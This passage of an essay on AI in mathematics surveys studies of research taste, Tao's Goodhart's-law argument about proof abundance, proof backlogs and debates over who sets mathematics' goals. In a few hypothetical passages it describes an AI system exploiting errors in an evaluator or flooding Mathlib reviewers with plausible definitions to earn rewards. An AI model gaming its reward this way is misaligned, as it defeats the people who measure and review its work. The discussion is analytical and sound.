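Recognising a good problem is different from producing one. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest problems and showed 24 of the valid ones, with no human-written problems for comparison, to 30 people. Their average scores for each model's problems ranged from 59 to 63 out of 100. In one problem, which averaged 75, the task is to find the remainder when d is divided by i, but the equations as printed give d = 11.4 and i = 3. Models whose judgements of human-written problems agreed with people's were no better than other models at judging the model-written ones.

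The gap is easier to see in computer science, where *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature from before 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in 2026 papers 18% as often as those papers matched one another. The proposals were closer to the papers on which problems to study than on how to tackle them.

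A proposal that matches no human paper can still be good, but experts gave such proposals the lowest ratings when they reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The study included fairly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best systems may do better.

*COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) presents a system that proposes theorems using citations between papers and dependencies in Mathlib. Busbib and Werman scored its proposals partly by how well they matched papers from 2024 and 2025. This scoring favours proposals that continue in directions mathematicians are already taking, so a question that starts a new direction would get little credit.

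### Agreement and common training

If people agree about what is interesting, they may be responding to something in the mathematics, or they may have learned the same preferences. *Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2024) compared British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates, and found agreement within and across the groups. But Matthew Inglis, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that in some of his other work, mathematicians had disagreed about the quality of proofs.

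Sa's doctoral thesis adds that people generally agreed about which objects were beautiful but seemed to disagree about what makes something beautiful. This favours learning from people's choices, because a formula based on their stated criteria might fit their judgements badly.

The agreement between mathematicians in Britain and China makes a purely local fashion less likely, but they learn many of the same theorems from similar textbooks. Gangloff accepts that agreement among people with a shared education is evidence only of a shared taste. A stronger test would need people who had developed mathematics separately, like the two isolated groups that Barkeshli and colleagues imagine.

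Agreement between language models is even weaker evidence, since they learn from much the same text. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight models to choose between two plans for continuing a machine-learning project, one from the project's own researchers and one from a similar paper. In 24 of the 80 choices, at least four models preferred the other paper's plan whichever option came first. Several models can therefore share a preference that the project's researchers do not have.

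### Taste without a stated objective

Mathematics students learn what is interesting without a formula, by reading, working on problems, and noticing what excites their teachers. A system that learns to predict mathematical text has some of the same evidence. Mathematicians explain in introductions why a problem matters, single out certain theorems in surveys, and stop mentioning definitions that nobody needs. To predict such text well, the system may have to learn what mathematicians value, even though its designers did not include value in its objective.

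The judge in Gangloff's study supports this argument, because nobody had trained it on the three groups of theorems. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence. Models saw the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and had to pick the one with many more citations. A model had to answer correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. On mathematics papers, GPT-5.4 succeeded 84.8% of the time without special training. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, improved from 79.9% to 89.7% after training on pairs from a collection of about 720,000.

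Another copy of Qwen3-30B, trained only on computer science papers, improved to 83.3% on mathematics. Some of what it learned about citations therefore applies across subjects. But citations also reflect fashion and how many people work in a field, so predicting them depends only partly on taste.

Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to reward a model for proposing research ideas. In comparisons judged by three other language models, its ideas beat those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they work.

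*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues that general ability is not enough to judge ideas that are hard to verify, and that models also need to learn from a field's publication record. Training on such records improved the models' judgement in all 24 combinations of model and field. This counts against relying on text prediction alone, but it supports the broader idea that taste can be learned without a formula, because a publication record is a set of examples.

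The comparison with students fails for new concepts. A system that predicts text learns what people are likely to write, and before anyone had defined a group, a page about groups was very unlikely. In about 70% of the pairs in Gangloff's data, the listed theorem had a less surprising statement than the unlisted one. This may be because famous theorems appear so often in the training text, but a system that relied on familiarity would still be biased against new ideas.

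Mathematicians also learn from their own failed proofs, as Abel did. A system that learned from text and also tried to prove things could learn from its own attempts which definitions help. If mathematicians adopted the concepts it produced, the first claim would be false, even though nobody had told the system what makes mathematics interesting. The studies so far show that models can often recognise work that mathematicians value, which is much easier than producing new concepts that mathematicians would adopt.

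## What happens when one measure of progress is maximised

A system trained to solve as many problems as possible would look for whatever raises the number solved. Tao (2026) considers what this could do to mathematics in the essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, based on a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work, and asks what mathematicians want from that work.

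Tao's partial list of goals includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress towards one goal usually brought progress towards the others. Somebody who solved a hard problem might invent a new technique, which other researchers then adopted, taught to students, explained in textbooks and applied. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they actually want.

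Tao expects the goals to diverge if people optimise one or two of them too hard. He cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and Marilyn Strathern popularised this wording.

Tao thinks AI is especially likely to trigger the law, for two reasons. Generative AI is optimised to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at producing work that looks right but is wrong. AI companies also have a financial incentive to produce results they can quote, such as benchmark scores. The first reason applies to proofs in ordinary prose but much less to proofs in Lean, which checks that a proof is correct but not whether it is worth having.

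### From solved problems to standard theory

Tao starts with the goal "Solve as many unsolved problems as possible" and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without getting what mathematicians want.

Wrong proofs can nominally meet the original goal. Long before AI, mathematicians with public email addresses received a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao therefore adds that somebody or something must verify the solutions.

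But a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it, including the people who prompted the AI system. The next version of the goal therefore requires authors to communicate their results clearly. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have almost flawless spelling and grammar but often dwell on trivialities and rush through the most original steps. First Proof's referees made the same complaint.

A readable proof may still have no effect on its field if other mathematicians don't use it. Authors can help them use it by describing their insights and false starts, but AI systems reveal little about how they reached a result, particularly when a company keeps the model's workings secret. Tao therefore adds that the community must digest and accept the solution. This depends on editors and referees, who mostly work without pay or credit.

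Finally, a published proof may be only the first one found, stated in an awkward special case. Over many years, mathematicians restate an important result in its natural generality, find a better proof, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao calls this canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable stage. With this addition, his goal has five stages: generating proofs, verifying them, explaining them, getting them accepted and absorbing them into the standard theory. He thinks mathematicians had previously stated only the first as a goal.

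Producing more proofs does not necessarily mean that mathematicians absorb more mathematics. Suppose that in a year they can verify 500 proofs, write up 300 of them clearly, referee 200 and absorb 20. If AI raises the number of new proofs from 500 to 5,000 and nothing else changes, mathematicians still absorb 20, while 4,500 proofs wait to be verified. If AI also speeds up verification, the proofs wait to be written up instead. Tao describes this as a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", and points out that journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce.

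### Goodhart's law with numbers

Goodhart's law does not follow merely from a measure being imperfect. Suppose that each paper has a true value and that the proxy equals this value plus an error. If the values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation between proxy and value is about 0.71.

Of 1,000 papers, the one with the highest true value would be, on average, 3.2 standard deviations better than the mean. The one with the highest proxy score would score about 4.6. Since values and errors are equally spread out, on average half of that score is value and half is error, so the paper's true value is about 2.3. This is almost a third less than the best paper's 3.2, but still far better than a random choice, which averages 0.

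Searching through more papers does not reverse the gain either. Choosing the top paper out of a million by the proxy gives an average value of 3.4, which is higher than choosing the top paper out of 1,000 by value itself. In this model, a company that generates enough papers can find a better one than a careful judge with fewer to choose from, even though the company uses a worse measure.

The result changes if some errors are extreme. Suppose that 1 paper in 100 has an error from a distribution 100 times as wide, perhaps because the proxy misreads certain papers completely. The table gives the average true value of the chosen paper:

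| Papers to choose from | Chosen by true value | Chosen by proxy, ordinary errors | Chosen by proxy, some extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With 10 papers, there is usually no extreme error, and the proxy works almost as well as before. With 1,000, there are about ten extreme errors, and the paper with the largest one nearly always scores highest. Because errors are unrelated to value, that paper is on average no better than one picked at random. A measure that works well in small trials can therefore become useless when a system searches many more candidates.

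A system that learns from its score can also search for errors in the evaluator. For example, if an evaluator measured unit distances too loosely, random arrangements of points would hardly ever exploit the error, but a search program would keep any variation that came closer to doing so.

If a measure's errors are independent of value, even extreme errors only bring the result down to average. Harder optimisation does damage only when a higher score comes at the expense of something else that matters. Suppose a research group has 10 hours a week, spends x of them proving theorems and the rest explaining them, and produces value equal to x(10 − x). The value rises from 9 to 25 as x goes from 1 to 5, so an observer would conclude that more proving means more value, but it then falls to 0 as x goes from 5 to 10. This model matches Tao's account best, because the goals advance together until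 people push one of them too far.

### Bessis on the theorem economy

A proxy can also stop correlating with true value because the papers themselves change. David Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, argues that this has happened to theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), he described a system in which mathematicians created value by introducing concepts but could earn jobs and prestige only by proving theorems. This worked because people find theorems so hard to prove that they usually need new concepts to do it. Solving a famous conjecture was therefore reliable evidence of a new idea.

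Bessis gives his own career as an example. He made his name by solving a classical conjecture in his field, but the key ingredient was a definition from a preprint he never submitted to a journal. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

If a machine can prove a theorem without forming a concept that people can use, its theorem is not evidence of a new idea. We could then infer little about papers by machines from a correlation of 0.71 among papers by people. But machine-proved theorems and new ideas are still partly linked, since mathematicians learned something from OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

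Bessis also describes a case in which producing a proof may have hindered understanding. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Contributors to Mathlib had spent several years formalising this work in Lean when a company called Math Inc, drawing on their earlier insights, produced a complete formal proof of about 200,000 lines. The code has no clear set of definitions and lemmas for others to build on. Someone could still turn it into good library mathematics, but Bessis thinks there is little reason to, because Math Inc has already taken the credit for being first.

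Patrick Massot, an expert in formalisation, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to work on less prestigious projects. If they follow his advice, producing a proof faster will have delayed the more useful one. But he made this forecast during a dispute, and a later AI system might do the reorganising with little effort.

Maximising the number of solved problems could also deplete what Bessis calls the Overhang, the value that people could gain just by connecting ideas already in the literature. For example, one mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for a different purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. The third gets the credit but usually adds new concepts and questions, which others can later connect. AI systems are well placed to find such connections because they can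 train on the whole literature, whereas Bessis estimates that a typical mathematician has read less than 0.1% of it. If they take solutions from the Overhang without adding concepts, the number of solved problems could rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Nobody knows how large the Overhang is, although Bessis expects it to be gigantic.

In the same essay, Bessis imagined a company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly this to happen. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recounts that by mid-November he had come to expect a proof soon, possibly in 2027 or 2028. The proof arrived two days after he gave a talk on the subject in Paris, and it was more than eight times as long as he had imagined. This bears out his warning about how fast theorem-proving would advance. It does not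 show that machines will remain bad at concepts, and Bessis does not think they will.

### Proofs waiting for readers

Queues of the kind Tao predicts have already appeared on the Erdős problems site. Thomas Bloom started the site in 2023, and Epoch AI counts 1,217 problems on it. In an earlier post, after the release of GPT-5.5, Tao reported an unprecedented backlog of nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions "pending assessment". By August, according to Tao, such sites held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them. Several people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

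OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October was much larger. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the 372 problems had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, the kind of background Tao thinks readers need.

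Before the release, OpenAI asked a group of mathematicians for advice. The group recommended publishing without waiting for people to verify the results, or even to understand all of them, according to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Nature*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London agreed, because people otherwise waste effort on theorems that somebody has already proved. A backlog of unread proofs causes problems, but so does keeping proofs secret until somebody has read them. In November, a committee of mathematicians introduced MathHelm (2026), a site for discussing AI-generated papers.

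Conferences provide better numbers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665, although the organisers had limited each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* also reports that submissions rose by 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

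STOC blames the increase in submissions on AI tools that make it much easier to write papers solving important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". If reviewers spend the same total time as before, each paper will get a little under half as much attention. This could make the conference worse at selecting good papers, even if the best submissions are better than ever. But the submission count doesn't show how many papers AI wrote, or how good they are. Some of the increase may come from people who understand their results and now work faster.

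The backlogs show that proofs are arriving faster than the later stages can process them, but not that mathematics is worse off, because many of the waiting proofs would not otherwise exist. Establishing that mathematics is worse off would require evidence that the increase in proofs has reduced how much people learn from one another.

### Litt on how progress could stall

In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) offers some evidence of this kind as part of an imagined future in which AI becomes better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He presented this scenario at an OpenAI summit as one to avoid and says it is not a prediction.

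Litt's story begins with trends already visible in August 2026. Mathematicians were posting more combinatorics papers each week, while activity on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for researchers, was declining. He finds it striking that answers had fallen along with questions. People had been moving to other sites for years, but he thinks AI caused much of the decline since the start of 2025. If mathematicians now ask AI instead, they may be learning just as much, but other readers of the site no longer see the answers.

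AI users were also repeating one another's work. Three groups found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige almost simultaneously, and two of them said that AI had found theirs. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and after Levent Alpöge posted it, an internal OpenAI model reproduced it. Litt thinks such repeats are worth roughly what the computation cost, plus a little information about what current models can do.

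Litt imagines that in 2027 universities still reward people for papers and solved conjectures, even though these have become easy to produce. The best career strategy is then to keep prompting an AI system, like someone playing a slot machine, to pick conjectures, try to solve them and check the results. Some people were already producing several short papers a day this way. People who do this gain no expertise, and hardly anyone reads their papers.

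Researchers also have a reason to stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and whoever finishes first gets the credit. Several colleagues told Litt that they have already stopped. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is the clearest example of harm here, because the reward for solving problems discourages conversations that produce ideas.

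In Litt's story, AI can cheaply translate the literature into Lean by 2028, and people find and repair many old errors. But the formal versions sometimes differ from the originals in ways readers may miss. Mathematicians can then trust the statements of old theorems more than the ideas behind them. From 2029, models also build theories and make conjectures, and Litt asks who will engage with the results.

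The argument is convincing about human understanding but does not obviously show that mathematics itself would stall. Duplicate papers waste money but don't remove other theorems, and models that build good theories could keep doing so without readers. Litt is more cautious in his later essay, where he says human understanding would stall and "possibly even mathematical progress in the abstract".

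Progress would be more likely to stall if AI models depended on people to digest mathematics. Tao thinks they do, because they learn from theories that people have spent centuries rebuilding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that training on published papers and forums worked less well than companies had hoped, so they paid mathematicians to write new material. However, AlphaProof improved by practising on problems with Lean checking its proofs. Such practice reduces the need for human explanations of proofs, though it doesn't teach a system which theories are worth building.

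### Can AI improve the later stages too?

One reply to Tao is that a company could train its systems to explain and referee proofs, in addition to finding them. Tao agrees that AI will probably become much better at exposition, but he worries that a measure of good writing would have the same weakness as a count of theorems.

A paper written by a person usually shows where the author struggled, through an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these signs to tell where to slow down. An AI system rewarded for smooth prose might remove them along with the typos, making the hardest step look as easy as the rest. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao had covered in frustrated notes as a young man. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

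Readability is an imperfect proxy for learning, but a company could test learning more directly. It could give two explanations of a proof to different groups of readers, set both groups a new problem that needs the same idea, and reward the explanation whose readers did better. An explanation that hid the hard step would probably lose. But while a system can check a million proofs in Lean, testing a million explanations on one reader each, at an hour apiece, would take about 500 years of full-time work. The company would probably train a model to predict the readers' results and use its predictions as the reward. The predictions would also be an imperfect proxy, and the system writing the explanations could learn to exploit their errors.

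Refereeing could be partly automated. Tao suggests that journals could save experts' time by using AI to filter out papers with missing attributions, inadequate verification or incoherent writing. He does not believe that journals can do without human referees. STOC allows reviewers to use language models with the authors' consent, but holds the reviewers responsible for their decisions.

STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. This resembles Tao's rule of thumb that nobody should publish a result unless the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. With 1,665 papers, watching every video once would take 555 to about 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. An author could also read out an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but holding live sessions would take even more of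 the committee's time.

Tao considers absorption into the standard theory the stage least open to optimisation by AI, because it requires a broad, slow consensus. But absorption involves two tasks. Somebody has to produce a better version of the theory, with more general statements, simpler proofs and reusable definitions, and mathematicians then have to decide to adopt it. Tao's argument is much stronger for the adoption than for the production.

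AI can help produce the better version. In April, Bessis thought that the best models had almost no ability to reorganise a formal proof into good library mathematics. In November, Sernau's group and Claude drastically shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That result makes it risky to assume that models will stay bad at reorganising proofs, although shortening a proof is not the same as finding the right definitions. Compression formulas are flawed, but they could reward part of the work.

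Adoption is different, because an AI system cannot adopt a definition on mathematicians' behalf. To this extent, Tao's view is true by definition. A system could still learn to predict which definitions mathematicians will adopt, but Gangloff's experiments show that this is hard before anybody has used the definitions. Collas explains that a trained ranking falls short because it optimises an existing proxy, and whether mathematicians can build on a concept is "a fact not available at ranking time".

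Definitions take a long time to be absorbed into the standard theory, and this delay protects absorption from being gamed only as long as nobody uses a quicker measure in its place. If a company rewarded its AI system for each definition that Mathlib accepted or an online textbook used, the system could flood Mathlib's reviewers with plausible definitions and write the textbooks itself. The definitions would then appear to be part of the standard theory before mathematicians had found out whether they were useful.

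## Who should decide what mathematics is for

A company that rewards its AI system for every definition Mathlib accepts has decided what the system should aim for, and mathematicians have to deal with the results. Arguments about who should make such decisions often confuse the question of whether machines can choose good problems with the question of whether their choices should determine what people pursue.

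Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports views from the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He was sceptical of colleagues who thought it would never build theories. Others replied that AI does not change why people might want to do mathematics, which is compatible with Tsimerman's view.

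Suppose an AI system ranks 100 open problems, and 20 years later mathematicians agree that its top ten produced the most new ideas. The system can then choose problems well for anyone who wants new ideas. A department that mainly wants to train students might still have good reason to choose different problems. The right to choose also doesn't depend on being good at choosing. For example, a patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about medicine.

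### Braverman on changing the rewards

Braverman, writing in December 2026, wants mathematicians to ask what they "will to happen" to their subject, and not only what will happen to it. In the past, people who proved a difficult theorem seldom had to argue about its significance, because the difficulty mostly established it. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, he thinks mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth talking about. Some do mathematics for understanding, and others for competition, joy, education or applications. Braverman does not rank these aims, but wants each camp to argue for its own and the community to decide how to combine them.

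Outsiders may call this moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that if somebody discovered at noon how to make gold from cheap metal, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they valued gold at almost nothing by dinner. The comparison fits the credit people get for proofs better than it fits the theorems themselves. A theorem is still useful however easily somebody proved it, just as cheap gold would still conduct electricity, but producing one more proof no longer deserves the same reward.

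It is dishonest to change a test in order to protect a failed prediction. Suppose someone said in 2024 that no machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis without real insight, and after a machine proved it, said that the proof required none. That person would be changing the test to avoid admitting a mistake. A hiring committee that stops rewarding solved conjectures because they now take little effort is not being dishonest in this way, because its criteria were not a prediction.

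Mathematicians have changed what they reward before. Barak (2026), in *Math after AI*, recalls that in sixteenth-century Italy they won jobs in equation-solving duels, so they kept their formulas secret. Proving theorems became the prized activity only later. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, argues that the present rewards already conflict with the values mathematicians profess. A recent petition warned that people working on a result that an AI system proves first may be "forced to abruptly abort these research projects", even if their work might have added insight. Sussman responds that no AI company stops mathematicians from rewarding a second proof that explains more, and that they would reward one if they valued understanding as much as they say.

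Braverman rejects the idea that mathematicians should race to stay ahead of AI, even in proposing good questions. If they valued only what AI cannot yet do, AI's progress would determine their values, and they might abandon work they still cared about. Jordan Ellenberg described a more familiar position in a 2014 book, comparing mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball. He wrote that if machines took over much of what mathematicians know as research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'"

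### An objective for choosing objectives

Someone might hope to avoid the argument about values by calculating which objective is best. Suppose a laboratory trains one system to solve open problems and another to shorten Mathlib, with these invented results:

| System trained to | Problems solved | Lines saved in Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Solve problems | 40 | 1,000 |
| Shorten Mathlib | 10 | 50,000 |

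The problem-solving system is better if the laboratory counts problems, and the other system is better if the laboratory counts lines. Since each system does better on its own objective, the laboratory cannot use the results to choose between the objectives.

The laboratory could use another measure, such as how many of each system's concepts mathematicians are using ten years later. But somebody has to choose that measure over alternatives such as the number of students who can explain the results, and any rule for making that choice also needs a justification. If an AI system picks the rule, somebody still has to decide to follow its advice. This regress stops only when people accept a goal without deriving it from a further rule. Braverman does not make this argument, but it supports his description of humans as "the ultimate reference point".

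People face the same regress. A mathematician who values understanding cannot keep justifying that value with ever more basic rules, and probably learned it from teachers. The argument therefore doesn't show that people's final goals are better justified than a machine's. Braverman needs the further premise that the question is about what matters to *us*. When people decide how to spend their own lives, what they care about is relevant in a way that a machine's training objective is not.

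Maddy's view offers another way to stop the regress. If some mathematics is objectively deeper, a machine might identify it when people do not. Somebody would still have to decide how much teaching or engineering to give up for depth.

Machines might still choose problems well once people have decided what mathematics is for. If mathematicians agreed that they wanted concepts useful in many fields, an AI system might find better problems for that purpose than they could, and learned measures of interest already capture part of what they value. People could even let a machine choose the purpose, but that would also be a choice, and perhaps one they could not take back. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, compares using AI to driving, and thinks it is fine to go faster than we can run as long as we can still steer.

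### Whose choice is it?

It also doesn't follow that academic mathematicians should do the choosing. OpenAI's staff decided to test a model on Erdős's problems, and Alpöge, at Anthropic, chose the Riemann hypothesis. No single body decides what mathematics is for. Companies decide how to use their computers, universities whom to hire, legislatures how much to spend on research, and mathematicians what to think about in their own time.

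Braverman's argument is more convincing about the rewards that mathematicians give one another, such as prizes and places in journals, than about other people's money. He points out that the whole academic research community in mathematics in the United States has only about 8,000 members, so supporting it costs little. This is a good reason for taxpayers to tolerate mathematicians' choices, but it does not entitle mathematicians to direct anyone else's research.

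Mathematicians' authority would be stronger if they agreed on what they offer. Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) asks whether their value to society lies in their theorems or in teaching the next generation to think critically. It answers all of the above, which leaves open how much each should count. Loh holds that a profession earns the right to remain by serving everyone, not itself. By that standard, the public should have some say in what mathematicians do.

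Braverman argues that if machines do most intellectual work, society will need many mathematically trained people in government, industry and daily life to keep humans in charge of the machines. This would justify training a lot of mathematicians, but it would not settle which theorems they should study.

### The case that people will lose the role

The programmer Fernando Borretti expects AI to become better than people at choosing problems. He wrote *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (Borretti, 2026) in August, the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. In it, he goes through the jobs that mathematicians hope to keep. They might direct AI systems towards promising areas, but he expects AI to surpass them in taste, so that a person who chose the direction would get worse results than one who gave the system a proof checker and paid for the computation. They might decide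 which results belong in the standard theory, but he expects AI to be better at this too. He thinks they could become students of what AI discovers, but only until the frontier is too far away to reach in a lifetime.

"Worse results" must mean worse by some standard, and a proof checker doesn't provide one. Borretti's standard seems to be technological success. AI systems would use new mathematics for science and then use that science for engineering, and companies that waited for people to understand every step would lose to those that didn't. This forecast about competition doesn't imply that people ought to want what the winning companies produce, and Borretti doesn't want it. He calls advanced AI a devil's bargain and writes, "We can choose to obsolete ourselves, and we can choose not to."

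Borretti is therefore closer to Braverman than his title suggests. They disagree mainly about how hard it would be to act on such a choice. If Borretti is right about competition, a company or department that held back alone would fall behind, so many would have to hold back together.

Borretti states his forecasts as certainties but says he does this for simplicity. He thinks the best argument against rapid progress is that training by reward works well where answers can be checked, as in formal proofs and programming, but may work poorly for tasks that depend on intuition. Choosing problems depends on intuition. In Epoch AI's November tests, models were still weak at recognising which findings matter. This fits the argument, but Borretti doubts that the weakness will persist after billions of dollars of effort.

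People still play chess and watch grandmasters, even though IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *On chess and mathematics*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician and national chess master, considers this very faint comfort for mathematicians. Häggström argues that chess exists because people enjoy playing and watching it, so replacing the players with machines would defeat the purpose. Society, however, pays for mathematics mainly because engineers, scientists and economists use it. People crossing a bridge want it to hold and do not much care who did the mathematics. If AI does better mathematics for less money, society has little reason to pay people to do it.

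Correspondence chess is no longer a contest of unaided human play. Players have days or weeks for each move, and organisers allow them to consult computers because they cannot prevent it. At the 2022 world championship, all 126 finished games were draws. Ten players shared the title, each helped by a win awarded when an opponent died. Mathematicians work unsupervised for months, so in this respect their research is more like correspondence chess than chess played at the board. Even if they agreed to prize unaided human work, they would have trouble telling which work was unaided.

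Häggström also considers defending mathematics as an art, but its audience is even smaller than opera's, because often only specialists in the same subfield can appreciate a beautiful new proof. He doubts that taxpayers would pay for these specialists' enjoyment.

### Usefulness as an objective

If society funds mathematics for its uses, usefulness might be the external objective that mathematicians have been unable to agree on. An AI system could earn a reward whenever its theorems helped someone design a bridge or a drug, and nobody would have to define depth or beauty.

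A reward for practical uses would often come very late. Barak quotes Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Both now have military and civilian uses, number theory in public-key cryptography and relativity in GPS. RSA, a public-key system based on prime numbers, dates from 1977. An AI system rewarded in 1940 for uses within 20 years would have received nothing for the number theory behind RSA.

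A longer horizon helps only if the designer gives distant rewards enough weight. In reinforcement learning, a reward t years away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, a benefit 37 years away counts for 0.95³⁷, or about 15% of its eventual value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 2%. Somebody has to choose γ, and lowering it from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the weight given to the same theorem by a factor of about seven.

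Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit. If a theorem improves both medical scanners and missile guidance, people disagree about whether the second use should raise or lower its score. Judging mathematics by its usefulness therefore restarts the regress. It rules out some objectives, such as the sheer number of theorems proved, but does not rank the rest.

The uses of mathematics are hard to foresee, but this is a weaker defence of human mathematicians than it may appear. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford observes that people developed large parts of mathematics because they found it beautiful, and that many of the results later proved useful. This is good evidence that curiosity can lead to useful results. To show that curiosity is the best guide, we would also need to know how many beautiful theories never found a use, and people remember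 those less readily than number theory. The curiosity also need not be human, since machines exploring widely might find as many useful ideas.

Barak argues more carefully that even if "artificial scholarly communities" could produce the same benefits as human ones, nobody could verify this in the near future, because uses take so long to appear. Replacing people soon would therefore be a gamble. This is a reason to keep human mathematicians for now, even if they don't choose better. It would be a weaker reason if AI also sped up science and engineering, as Borretti expects, because people might then find uses for a theorem within a few years.

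Society may also fund mathematics for reasons other than its uses. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that society has long supported pure mathematics as knowledge worth having, and that endowments restricted to academic mathematics will give it some stability. Häggström accepts that pure mathematics gets funding, but believes it would get almost none if mathematics as a whole were not so useful. Neither side offers figures. Governments do fund research on dinosaurs, which hardly anyone expects to be useful, but far more people are interested in dinosaurs than in new proofs.

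Political pressure may settle this question first. *Understanding AI* mentions a White House report that recommended moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that market forces will take over pure mathematics and make it "once again inseparable from utility".

### Proposals for research with AI

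The *Leiden Declaration*, Etingof and Gerovitch's essay and Barak's essay would all keep people in charge of mathematics, but they assign different work to AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference in the Netherlands, and a working group of 16, including Michael Harris, published it in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

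| | Who sets the questions | What AI does | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leiden Declaration* | Mathematicians, by their view of what is significant | Serves as an optional tool, which authors disclose | Peer reviewers, with human authors responsible for correctness |
| Etingof and Gerovitch's laboratory | A teacher and students, in discussion | Responds to their notes and comments on drafts | The group, by checking and discussing the response |
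| Barak | Self-governing research communities, possibly with questions from AI | May solve and pose problems, explain results and build theories | Those communities, without following every step |

The Leiden group fears that mathematicians will give priority to questions because AI can attack them rather than because experts think they matter. A grant committee that counts results could cause this unintentionally, because researchers would move towards problems that AI solves quickly, whatever they think of them. The group therefore wants universities and governments to pay for laboratories and computing that are independent of industry. It concedes that mathematicians do not have the standing in companies that they have in universities and public policy, so its recommendations to companies depend on the companies' goodwill.

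It would be expensive for mathematics departments to pursue their own questions with AI agents. According to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens, and only a few providers offer the strongest agents. Even if a department chooses its own questions, its ability to answer them may depend on what a company charges.

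Critics disagree about whether the Declaration protects the right things. Bachman, in an essay also called *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks it states mathematicians' values well but makes recommendations that do more to preserve their culture than those values. The rule that automated systems must never receive credit fits this criticism, since readers could understand a proof equally well without the rule. The demand for peer review, however, helps people find out whether a result is right. Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the Declaration. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that he saw no practical way to slow AI down. He imagines mathematicians as curators who might select from a huge number of machine results and write books about them. He would give more credit to people who explain such results than to people who generate them.

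Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually become better at prioritising questions. They still want mathematicians to do it, because they think the purpose of finding truths is to expand human knowledge and not just to accumulate theorems. In a shorter version of their essay, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) describe how a small laboratory could work:

1. The group meets to exchange ideas, and students take notes.
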